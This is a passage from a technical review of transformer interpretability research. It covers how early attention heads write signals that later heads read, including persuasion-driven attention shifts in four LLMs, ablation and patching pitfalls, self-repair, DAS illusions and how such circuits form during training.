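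The share of the effect that comes from the attention pattern also depends on the inputs. In an earlier version of the study, the altered prompt rewrote one document instead of adding an instruction to it. Replacing the whole output of L17H24 raised the probability of the original choice by 32.1 points, almost the same as in the later version. Replacing only the pattern raised it by 21.5 points, or 67 percent of that effect, compared with 99 percent in the later version. Other details of the experiment may also have changed, so the rewritten documents may not fully explain the difference.

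Testing heads one at a time can miss part of their combined effect. In Qwen, replacing the outputs of the two decision heads separately raised the probability of the correct answer by 28.0 and 36.0 points. Replacing both at once raised it by 79.7 points, more than the 64.0-point sum. When only one output is replaced, that head copies the correct option while the other still copies the wrong one, which may explain the difference.

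### Why changing the attention is enough

An attention pattern can have this much influence because the decision heads copy whichever option they attend to. To check this, the researchers averaged the residual stream over each option's tokens and multiplied each average by a decision head's OV matrix. For L17H24, the result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the head's average output when the model chose that option.

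The outputs of head L17H24 form four clusters, one per option label, near the corners of a triangular pyramid. When persuasion succeeds, the output moves from the correct option's corner to another option's corner. Three dimensions hold most of this information. Patching only those dimensions raised the probability of the correct answer by 50.4 points, compared with 47.4 for patching the whole output in the same run. Patching everything outside them lowered it by 0.4 points.

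Option C has the same label and text in both prompts, so moving the head's attention to C is enough to make the head write C's corner. The passage therefore doesn't need to change what the head copies from an option's tokens.

### A single feature on the answer options

The next step was to find what draws a decision head to one option rather than another. For each head, the researchers looked for one query direction $u_q$ and one key direction $u_k$, both of length one, that reproduce its attention scores as closely as possible:

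$$s_{ij} \approx \gamma\,(u_q^\top x_i)\,(u_k^\top x_j)$$

Here $i$ is the last token of the prompt, $j$ is a source token, and $\gamma$ is a constant that comes from the weights. The actual fit also includes the rotary position encoding, which makes $\gamma$ vary with distance. The query part is the same for every source token, so when it is positive, as it was on every test prompt, it cannot change which option scores highest. Its size affects how sharply the head favours that option. Suppose two options have components of 1.0 and 0.5 along $u_k$. If $\gamma$ times the query part is 4, their scores differ by 2, and the first option gets 88 percent of the attention between them. If that product is 1, the first option gets 62 percent.

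The study calls the component along $u_k$ the option-routing feature. One pair of directions captures much of a head's attention but not all of it. On prompts held out from the fit, the three tokens with the highest approximate scores overlapped with the head's actual top three by 64 to 83 percent, depending on the head and task.

The steering test removed this feature's direction from the decision head's keys at every token, then added it back at the end of one target option, at eight times its usual standard deviation. The edit affected only the head's attention from the last token, not its values. The test used each prompt four times, once with each option as the target, so an edit with no effect would score exactly 25 percent.

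| Model | Heads edited | Target chosen, factual questions | Target chosen, source selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1 | 55.7% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1 | 75.9% | 61.2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1 | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 89.5% | 71.6% |

Steering the same feature through the heads' values instead of their keys gave 25.0 percent in every case. Steering random directions through the keys gave 24.5 to 25.1 percent.

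This is strong evidence that changing the attention of one or two heads can change the answer. It doesn't measure how much of a passage's natural effect depends on the feature, because the edit is far larger than the feature's normal variation and removes the feature from the competing options. Even with an edit this large, Llama-3 chose the target on only 56 percent of factual trials, so other parts of L17H24's attention score, or other heads, must also influence the choice.

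### The early heads that change the feature

The decision heads read the signal. To find the heads that write it, the researchers compared the model's runs on each misleading passage and its anonymised version. The two versions differ only in the wrong answer's name, so any difference between the runs must originate at that name.

In the earlier version of the study, patching the attention outputs of layers 8 to 12 together at the answer-option tokens had the strongest effect in Llama-3. Leaving out one layer at either end weakened the effect markedly. The main writers are therefore five to nine layers before L17H24, so they are early only relative to that head.

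In the later version, the researchers tested individual heads in every layer before the decision heads. They kept a head if it gave the passage at least 10 percent of its attention from the option tokens and if patching its output at those tokens changed the correct answer's probability by at least one point. They then chose eight of these heads in each model and patched them at the same time. The table shows how much of the probability difference between the two prompts this transferred.

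| Model | Layers searched | Inserting the misleading signal | Removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0–16 | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0–28 | 12% | 63% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0–17 | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0–23 | 32% | 26% |

Eight heads account for a large part of the effect in Llama-3 and OLMo-2, and for much less in Qwen3. In Gemma-3, removing the signal has a far larger effect than inserting it. Part of the reason may be that Gemma-3 already assigns the correct answer a probability close to 1 without the name, so a moderate change in logits barely changes the probability. But removal also had the larger effect on the logits, changing the margin between the correct and the misleading answer by 11.9, compared with 4.5 for insertion. The eight heads in Gemma-3 may depend on a signal from other components to have their full effect.

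The study's description of these heads as reading persuasive keywords is only partly accurate. About 40 percent of their attention from the misleading option's tokens went to the passage. Of that, 29 percent went to the wrong answer's name, 53 percent to other words, and the rest to punctuation. The name makes up only 5.5 percent of the passage's tokens, so it does get much more attention than its length would predict.

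#### Freezing and replay from the early layers

The eight-head patches measure a total effect. The freezing and replay experiments, which patch one earlier attention layer at a time, test how much of an early effect depends on the decision heads' attention patterns. They used 188 prompt pairs for Llama-3, 107 for Gemma-3, 294 for OLMo-2 and 279 for Qwen3.

In all four models, the decision heads' attention patterns accounted for a substantial part of the early layers' effect. Whether the researchers inserted or removed the misleading signal, replaying those patterns reproduced much of the change in the answer, and freezing them eliminated much of it. Sun and colleagues plot these effects layer by layer but do not give an overall percentage for each model.

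The other experiments are not a sound basis for estimating that percentage. For Llama-3, the eight early heads transfer 72 percent of the difference between two prompts, and L17H24's pattern has 89 percent of the effect of its whole output. The product of these figures, 64 percent, isn't the share of the early heads' effect that passes through L17H24's pattern, because the 72 percent includes effects through other readers and the 89 percent comes from a comparison with a neutral prompt that has no passage.

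### When the inputs change what a head copies

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied a task in which values usually matter more. Their prompts contain 200 letters, each a B or a C, followed by 50 As. Pythia-410M then has to continue with "various" or "successful", neither of which is correct. The researchers measured how the logit difference between the two words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and called this change the count effect.

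They searched for small sets of heads that strongly influenced the count effect at the last token, and then patched either the patterns or the values of some of these heads. If $\Delta$ is the count effect and $\Gamma$ is the change that a patch produces, the patch's recovery score is

$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

A score of 1 means that the patch reproduced the effect exactly.

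| Order of the letters | Heads patched | Pattern only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | L10H2 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Cs first | L13H5, L19H6, L20H2 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | L10H2, L15H10, L17H3 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | L14H7, L17H3, L19H14 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

Values recovered more of the effect than patterns in three of the four orders, while patterns did slightly better with the Cs first. The letters and counts are the same in every row, so the order of the evidence alone can change which route matters more, although the rows also use different heads because the researchers selected them separately for each order.

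The scores measure how close a patch comes to reproducing the full effect, rather than its share of the effect. If the count effect is 2, a patch that produces a change of 1.7 scores 0.85, and so does one that overshoots to 2.3. The two scores for an order can add up to more than 1, as they do in every row.

Values probably matter more here because changing the count changes the letters themselves. If a head always spreads its attention evenly over the 200 letters, raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 raises the share of its attention on Bs from 25 to 75 percent. The attention pattern stays the same, and only what the head copies changes. In the persuasion study, by contrast, the answer options stay the same and the passage changes which one the head selects.

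The experiment splits up the effects of heads that read a signal, but it does not identify an early head that writes one. Li and colleagues patched heads in layers 10 to 20 of 24 and changed their outputs only at the last token. They also began the search by ranking all 384 heads by their direct contribution to the two answer words and discarding the lower half, which could easily have removed an early head that works by changing later attention.

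### Keys and values stored from an earlier token

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) traces the downstream effects of a single component, though that component is an MLP neuron rather than an attention head. When prompted to pick a whole number between 1 and 30, Qwen3-4B answers 17. Increasing the activation of one neuron in layer 29, at the last token before the answer, changes the answer to 15.

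Both answers begin with the digit 1, which makes the routes easier to separate. The researchers edited the neuron only before the model produced the 1, and the edit was off when the model processed that digit. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that later tokens can attend to them. The edit therefore had no direct effect on the second digit and could reach it only through the keys and values stored at the edited position, in layers 30 to 35.

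The edit changed the log-probability of 7 minus that of 5 from 0.390 to −0.030. Swapping all the affected keys and values between the edited and unedited runs reproduced the other run's answer exactly. Smaller swaps showed which parts mattered:

| Cache entries swapped | Share of the edit's effect |
|---|---|
| Keys and values, layers 30–35 | 100% |
| Keys and values, layers 32–33 | About 68% |
| Values only, layers 32–33 | About 54% |
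| Keys only, layers 32–33 | About 14% |

In these two layers, values had almost four times the effect of keys. This fell just short of the researchers' preset standard for "dominance", which required values to have at least 80 percent of the joint effect in both directions.

Swapping keys and values does not fully separate the effects of patterns from those of content. Changing a value in layer 32 changes that layer's output, which can change the queries in layer 33 and therefore where its heads attend. So some of the 54 percent may pass through attention patterns. Freezing layer 33's patterns during the value swap would show how much.

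#### Later MLPs can amplify one reader

Huang and Liu also traced the signal through one of its readers, head 26 in layer 33. They patched this head and, separately, the other 31 heads in the layer as a group. Both patches shifted the second digit back towards 7, and their immediate contributions to the logits were almost equal, at 0.022 for head 26 and 0.023 for the group. But head 26's final effect was 0.153, about four and a half times the group's 0.034.

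The difference arises in the MLPs of the last two layers. When the researchers held those MLPs' outputs fixed, head 26's effect fell to 0.033 and the group's to 0.031, so the MLPs accounted for more than three quarters of head 26's effect but less than a tenth of the group's. A reader's direct contribution to the logits can be a poor estimate of its total effect, even when only two layers follow it.

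These results come mainly from one prompt, which the researchers chose because the edit changed its answer. In that prompt, 17 and 15 were nearly tied from the start. On a second prompt, the same neuron and head shifted the probabilities in the same directions, but the answer was always 17. The study therefore shows that an upstream change can act mainly through values, but not how common this is.

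### Comparing the cases

Some of these experiments divide a reader's effect by route, while others follow a change from an earlier component. The table keeps them apart.

| Model | Writer | Readers | Intervention | Result by route | Readers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | None: splits a reader | Layer 17 | Replace the pattern | Pattern: 89% of the head's effect | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | None: splits a reader | Layer 29 | Replace the pattern | Pattern: 87% | 1 |
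| OLMo-2 7B | None: splits a reader | Layer 18 | Replace the pattern | Pattern: 74% | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B | None: splits readers | Layer 24 | Replace the pattern | Pattern: 71% and 78% | 2, separately |
| All four models above | One earlier attention layer at a time | Layers 15–17, 28–29, 18 and 24, in the same order | Freeze and replay patterns | Pattern: substantial | 5, 2, 2 and 2 |
| Pythia-410M | None: splits readers | Layers 10–20 | Patch patterns or values | Pattern scores 0.12–0.72, value scores 0.61–0.92 | 1 or 3 at a time |
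| Qwen3-4B | One MLP neuron, layer 29 | Layers 32–33 | Swap stored keys or values | Keys 14%, values 54% | All heads in two layers |

The percentages for the persuasion study are for factual questions.

These results show no typical share of the effect running through attention patterns. Model architecture can't fully explain the differences, because the persuasion and number studies used closely related versions of the same Qwen model, yet patterns mattered more in one and values in the other. The kind of change in the input is a better candidate. Patterns should matter most when the signal selects among contents that stay the same, as with the answer options, and values should matter more when it changes the contents themselves, as with the letters. This fits the cases here, but no experiment has tested it by varying both kinds of change within one task.

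The direct effect on the output is zero in both cases that follow a change from an earlier component, because the change occurs at a token before the one where the model makes its prediction. Even where a direct path exists, it may contribute very little. In a two-layer model, cutting the first-layer heads' direct path to the output lowers accuracy by only 0.01 points. A small direct effect does not imply a large effect through attention patterns. In the number study, the neuron has no direct effect on the second digit but still acts mainly through values.

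None of these experiments measures how much of a single early head's effect runs through later attention patterns. The writers are whole attention layers in one experiment and an MLP neuron in another, and the remaining rows start at the reader. The freezing and replay experiments come closest, but they cover at most five readers in any model, so they could miss much of the effect that runs through attention patterns.

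## When do ablation and patching give the wrong answer about an early head?

A head's measured effect depends on what replaces its output, and later components may respond in ways that hide the effect. Early heads are especially easy to misjudge because little of their output may remain by the final layer.

### Choosing the replacement

Suppose an early head writes a number close to 5 on every prompt: 5.1 if a statement is true and 4.9 if it is false. A later component adds $10\,(w - 5)$ to the logit difference between "True" and "False", where $w$ is the number the head wrote. On a true statement it therefore adds 1. The measured effect of the head varies widely with the replacement:

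| Replacement on a true statement | Number written | Added to the logit difference | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 1 | |
| Average over many prompts (mean ablation) | 5.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value from the matching false statement (patching) | 4.9 | −1 | 2 |
| Zero (zero ablation) | 0 | −50 | 51 |

Mean ablation, patching from a matched prompt and resample ablation all keep the 5. Mean ablation measures how much the model depends on the part of the output that varies between texts. Patching measures how much the difference between the two prompts matters. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which tests whether the output has to fit the current text.

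Zero ablation measures how much the model depends on the head writing anything at all. In the example, 50 of the 51 points come from losing the constant 5. A real component is also unlikely to respond linearly all the way down to zero, a value it never receives in normal use, so the result is hard to predict or interpret.

However, mean ablation can fail to remove a signal that is the same in every text. The vector that makes the start token an attention sink in LLaMa2 is one such signal, so mean ablation would leave it intact, and the component that writes it would wrongly appear not to matter. Positional signals can survive for the same reason. A head that writes $1/t$ writes 0.25 at position 4 in every text, so if a researcher calculates a separate average for each position, the replacement at position 4 is also 0.25. Averaging over positions as well as texts removes the signal.

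Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on a common scale. If a component has the value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its matched partner, with midpoint $m$, then replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2\,(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

The normal value has a dose of +1, the partner's value −1, and the midpoint 0. In the example, zero ablation has a dose of −50.

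Mean ablation can also be a large dose. If the head writes 5.09 on one prompt of a pair and 5.07 on the other, replacing its output with the mean, 5, gives a dose of −8, which is eight times as far from the midpoint as the partner's value. The dose is this large because the two outputs barely differ, so the same ablation is a mild change on some prompts and an extreme one on others.

#### Normalisation can hide the damage

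Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final layer normalisation enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the resulting change in the correct token's logit:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head directly adds 0.25 to it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.255, so the logit rises by 0.045 even though the head's direct contribution was positive.

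Rushing and Nanda observed such rises when they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. No head or MLP comes after it, so only normalisation could have caused them. For another head in that layer, they examined the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation.

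### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later heads and MLPs can also make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer directly contributed to the model's preferred token.

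In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

A toy model in the same paper shows why a small ablation effect is ambiguous. The output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a head's contribution and $f$ is a later component's response. With $x = 3$, there are two ways for an ablation to have no effect:

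| Mechanism | Normal run | Head removed |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Ablation measures an effect of zero when the head's contribution is erased before it reaches the output. It also measures zero under self-repair, where the head normally supplies the whole output but the model has a substitute when the head is removed.

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the prediction improved. They attribute possibly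 30 percent of self-repair to normalisation, and some of the rest to small sets of MLP neurons that stop cancelling the head's output when it is removed.

#### Compensation that was already there

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that compensate for a missing component were already opposing its signal, and that removing the signal removes the opposition. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that something switches on when a component is missing.

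Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the logit difference and a later neuron that reads the head's output contributes −0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit difference falls by only 0.3. This looks like 70 percent self-repair, although no backup component took over.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the difference between true and false statements. In Llama-3 8B, it was a single neuron in layer 18 of 32. The researchers varied these neurons' signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the answer at each dose. If a direction $r$ responds in proportion, its contribution follows a straight line:

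$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A backup that switches on at some threshold would produce a bend rather than a straight line. The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they opposed the signal, and 16 had a positive slope. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ well. Because those two doses lie between the fitted ones, this test is better at ruling out an abrupt switch than a gentle curve.

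In the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. The difference may come from the interventions, since removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping in the opposite value doesn't necessarily do so.

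Some backup behaviour is harder to fit into this account. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examines retrieval heads in Pythia-410M, which copy information from earlier in the text. It reports that removing ten of these heads one by one steadily reduced the activity of copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token the model is about to predict. This matches the idea that opposition disappears with the signal.

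The backup heads' contribution also grew. But when the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected backup heads, those heads' contribution did not grow. These backup heads must therefore respond to changes elsewhere in the model, and a fixed response to the retrieval heads' direct input is not enough to explain their behavior.

#### What this means for an early writer

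The 70 percent figure does not apply to early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect, but ablating them had large total effects. They also found that compensation in these layers was only weakly related to direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also measured how models repair direct effects, and found this repair mainly in later layers. Neither study measures how well a model replaces a signal that works by changing where later heads attend.

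Compensation for such a signal could happen in two places. Another writer could supply the same information, in which case the readers would keep attending where they did before. Or the readers could lose the signal and change their attention, and later components could make up for the effect on the answer. Recording the readers' attention as well as the answer separates the two cases. Wang found an extreme example of readers having a small effect in GPT-2 large, where ablating the five clearest induction heads destroyed only 3.6 percent of the model's induction gain. The previous-token signal would look almost useless in a test that measured only its effect on the answer through those five heads.

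Checking the readers can also give evidence against a proposed writer. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, gave Llama-3.1-70B sequences such as AAABAAA and asked for the next symbol. Heads that attend to repeated symbols were mostly a little earlier than heads that represent the abstract pattern, with median layers of 28 and 33 out of 80, so they could have supplied the pattern. Zeroing 130 of the earlier heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the later heads' outputs with 100 percent accuracy. The later heads evidently do not need these 130 heads to represent the pattern, though other heads may have filled in for them.

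### When later layers erase a signal

Direct logit attribution treats a head's output as if it stayed in the residual stream until the end. For an early head, later layers may use the output and then erase it.

An informal forum study found such a case in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer. Head L0H2 writes a vector in layer 0 that remains in the residual stream through layer 1. In layer 2, six heads write vectors in nearly the opposite direction. Across 300 prompts, these heads typically removed about 90 percent of L0H2's vector.

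To test whether these heads respond to L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output from the values that layer-2 heads copy, but left it in place for everything else. Most of the erasure stopped, so the six heads erase L0H2's output largely by copying it with its sign reversed.

The researchers looked for prompts where direct logit attribution would be misleading. In one, the model predicted "bottom" after the text "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". Direct logit attribution gave L0H2 substantial credit for this prediction. But the credit stayed the same when L0H2 was fed an unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the words in the prompt. Its output happens to point partly towards "bottom", and layer 2 removes most of it.

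Attribution also gives the six cleanup heads misleading scores. If L0H2's output adds 1.0 to a logit and the cleanup heads subtract 0.9, attribution shows one strongly helpful head and six harmful ones, although together they add only 0.1. L0H2 resembles a head that writes position information, but the study did not establish which components use its output before the cleanup heads remove it.

#### Scoring a writer by its readers

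*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports the same problem in a larger model, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 small. A vector written before the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one written in the last third of the model keeps up to eight tenths. Ranking components by their effect on the logits therefore favours late ones.

Oskin also tested whether the unembedding can identify which components influence one another. Oskin first scored writers through the unembedding and readers in the coordinates of their own layer, and the two scores were unrelated (correlation −0.02). When Oskin scored both in the reader's coordinates, the correlation rose to 0.28, and the connections beat a random control in 76 percent of cases. The correlation is still modest, but it shows that a connection can appear absent because the writer was measured against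 the wrong target.

Splitting up the reader's own input, as the tracing methods for attention scores do, avoids this problem. The contributions to that input are positive or negative, and most of them cancel. Oskin found that about a dozen earlier components supply 90 percent of the net input to a typical MLP unit. Counting absolute sizes instead would include many thousands of components.

A component can also have most of its effect through one reader. In another experiment, Oskin installed a new component to drive an existing unit two layers later, and 86 percent of the component's effect passed through that unit. Because Oskin built one end of this route, the result shows that the route is possible but not how often trained models use it.

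### When the softmax is saturated

*Attribution Patching* describes its linear estimates as decent for small changes, such as patching one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as patching the whole residual stream. The estimates can also miss a large effect when a later head that reads the signal already puts nearly all its attention on one token.

Suppose a reader gives token A only 0.001 of its attention and token B the rest. Attending to A adds 2 to the logit difference and attending to B subtracts 2. If $p$ is the attention on A, the reader contributes $4p - 2$. A signal from an early head that raises A's attention score by 10 increases the attention on A to 0.957 and the reader's contribution by 3.82.

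The gradient at the start gives a very different answer. The slope with respect to A's score is

$$4p(1-p) = 4 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \approx 0.004$$

Multiplying by 10 gives an estimated effect of 0.04, about 1 percent of the real one. A search that kept only the largest estimates would discard the early head.

Estimating from the slope with the signal on also gives a wrong answer. That slope is 0.166, so the estimated effect of removing the signal is 1.66. The large gap between this and the earlier estimate of 0.04 is a sign that the straight-line assumption has failed. Using the slope halfway between the two scores gives 4.50, which is much closer to the actual effect of 3.82 but still 18 percent too high.

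Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that the 2024 paper on AtP*, a refined form of attribution patching, had already pointed out that gradients miss saturated attention. The cure is to take the softmax out of the approximation:

1. Calculate the query or key with the signal on.
2. Recompute the head's attention weights exactly, using the real softmax.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that weight.

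In the example, the attention on A rises by 0.956 and the attention on B falls by the same amount. The gradients are 2 and −2, so the estimate is 3.82, which is exactly right. In a real model, the estimate would still approximate everything after the attention weights, including the softmaxes of later heads.

Gradient estimates often work well for heads with a large effect on the answer. Pinier and colleagues compared them with real patches of head outputs in Llama-3.1-70B and found a correlation of 0.983, with 95 percent of the top 20 heads in common. This is good evidence that gradient estimates can find the most influential heads on that task. But even when the overall correlation is high, the estimates can be badly wrong for a few heads, and an early head with saturated readers is likely to be one of them.

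### When a learned direction creates its own effect

Researchers sometimes use training to find the direction that carries a signal. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they adjust a direction until replacing the part of the residual stream along it with the corresponding part from another prompt makes the model give the answer that fits the other prompt. This can find a direction that changes the answer even though the model doesn't normally use it.

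Take a stream with two coordinates. Changing the prompt adds 1 to the first coordinate, which nothing reads. The answer equals the second coordinate, which the prompt does not affect. The change between prompts is $\Delta = (1, 0)$, so patching the whole state leaves the answer as it was. Now patch only the part along the diagonal direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$d\,(d^\top \Delta) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

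This adds 0.5 to the second coordinate, so the answer changes by 0.5. The rest of the change is $(0.5, -0.5)$, which would move the answer back by 0.5. Patching the whole state includes both parts, so their effects cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

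They connect this geometry to earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, who call such effects an illusion. In that account, a part of the state that the output ignores activates a normally dormant pathway. On the indirect object task, patching one learned direction in an MLP lowered the logit difference by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole MLP did not lower it.

Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful, because they may reveal causal structure latent in the model. The two sides are partly answering different questions. The patch shows what the model can do when someone edits its state this way. But a claim that heads share a signal is about what the model does on ordinary text, so the failure of the whole-state patch is a serious problem for that claim.

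The size of a direction's effect does not show whether the direction is genuine. Makelov and colleagues also tested a direction in the residual stream that they considered faithful to the model's computation. Patching along it lowered the logit difference by 140.7 percent, while patching the whole state lowered it by 123.6 percent.

#### Attention that the model would not normally pay

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how common such excesses are in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. They compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence position. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them, or 90 percent. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the answer although patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small.

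Patching only a learned direction sometimes moved the answer more than patching the whole state. One of the larger gaps occurred in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, on a short movie review that included the words "I cherished it". The researchers patched the state at the verb in layer 10 with the state from a review of the opposite sentiment. Patching the whole state moved the answer by 9 percent of the difference between the model's answers to the two reviews, while patching only the learned direction moved it by 86 percent. When they froze all later attention patterns, 89 percent of the learned direction's effect disappeared.

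The saturated reader from the previous example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reader's score for token A is twice the second coordinate of A's state. Changing the prompt adds $(10, 0)$, so the score stays the same and A keeps 0.001 of the attention. Patching along the diagonal instead adds $(5, 5)$, which raises the score by 10 and the attention on A to 0.957.

Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a token with a small attention weight $\alpha$ starts to receive a large share when its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A learned direction can cross this threshold even where the whole state doesn't change the score. Their formula covers the first layer that reads the patched state, and in practice it did not predict well where the effect would run through attention. In the movie review, the attention rose mainly in later layers.

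Across all the places tested, freezing attention removed 58 percent of the amount by which DAS's effect exceeded that of whole-state patching, but only 10 percent of the effect of whole-state patching. A single learned direction can therefore change where later heads attend, which is what researchers look for in a shared signal, even if the model does not use that direction for this purpose.

The excess depends on how researchers choose the direction. Patching along the average difference between two classes of prompt, which needs no training, had 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole state. The average gradient had 0.93 times the effect, and a direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the effect. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole state, rather than to produce the other answer, also removed most of the excess.

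Whole-state patching is a useful reference because it doesn't require choosing a direction. But it measures only the net effect, so two signals that later heads use could cancel each other out. This is less likely when the prompts differ in only one respect.

### Checks for a claim about a shared signal

These checks address the most likely errors in a claim that many later heads use something an early head writes:

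1. Compare at least two replacements for the head's output. If the signal might be a position or a sink marker, one of them should remove what stays the same across texts.
2. Change the signal in small steps between its values on two matched prompts before trying to delete it. A proposed reader should respond within this normal range.
3. Record where the readers attend and what they write, as well as the final answer.
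4. Repeat the intervention with later components frozen, apart from the readers under test. If the effect grows, compensation was hiding part of it.
5. Do not exclude an early head because of a low direct logit attribution or a small gradient estimate. Patch it into the queries and keys of likely readers, especially readers with saturated attention.
6. If training produced the direction, patch the whole state at the same place and compare the effects on the readers' attention. Treat any excess as a property of the intervention until other evidence shows that the model uses the direction.

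## How do shared signals form during training?

A shared signal helps only when the model has both an early head that writes it and later heads whose weights respond to it. A newly initialised model has neither. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change to it would lower the loss, so it strengthens each part very slowly while the other is missing.

### One writer and several readers

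A small calculation shows how this delays learning. Let $a$ be the strength with which a writer adds a signal, and let $b_1, \dots, b_k$ be the strengths with which $k$ readers use it. The loss is

$$L = \big(1 - a\,(b_1 + \dots + b_k)\big)^2$$

so the model solves the task when $a$ times the readers' total strength, $S = b_1 + \dots + b_k$, equals 1. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the strengths at these speeds:

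$$\dot a = 2\,(1 - aS)\,S \qquad\qquad \dot b_i = 2\,(1 - aS)\,a$$

The writer's growth rate depends on the readers' total strength, and each reader's growth rate depends on the writer's strength. If all the strengths are zero, none of them changes. With one reader and both strengths at 0.01, each grows at a rate of 0.02. If the reader were already at 1 and the writer still at 0.01, the writer would grow at a rate of 1.98, about a hundred times as fast.

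When $a$ and $S$ are near zero, $1 - aS$ is almost 1, so $\dot a \approx 2S$ and $\dot S \approx 2ka$. Combining these gives $\ddot a \approx 4ka$, so the writer and readers grow like $e^{2\sqrt{k}\,t}$. The growth rate rises with the square root of the number of readers, $k$, because every reader adds to the writer's gradient.

As the strengths grow, they approach the ratio $S/a = \sqrt{k}$. If they start in that ratio, the product $p = aS$ follows an S-shaped curve given by $\dot p = 4\sqrt{k}\;p\,(1-p)$. In the table, each run starts at $p = 0.0001$, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

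| Readers | Time until p = 0.5 | Final strength of the writer | Final strength of each reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

With one reader, $p$ takes 1.75 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 1.10 to reach 0.9. If $p$ starts at one millionth, the first stage takes 2.90 units, but the second still takes 1.10. The loss therefore plateaus for a time that depends on where $p$ starts, then drops. Fixing the writer at 1 from the start removes the plateau, and the reader gets halfway in 0.35 units.

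This illustration doesn't establish anything about real models. It assumes that the writer is useful only through its readers and that all readers push the output the same way, and it leaves out the softmax. Most language models also train with optimisers such as Adam, which scale up small gradients, so the wait near zero could be much shorter.

### Induction heads in a controlled setting

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experimental study of this process in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs on a few-shot task. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the right answer is 0. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model cannot memorise them and has to get the answer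 from earlier in the sequence.

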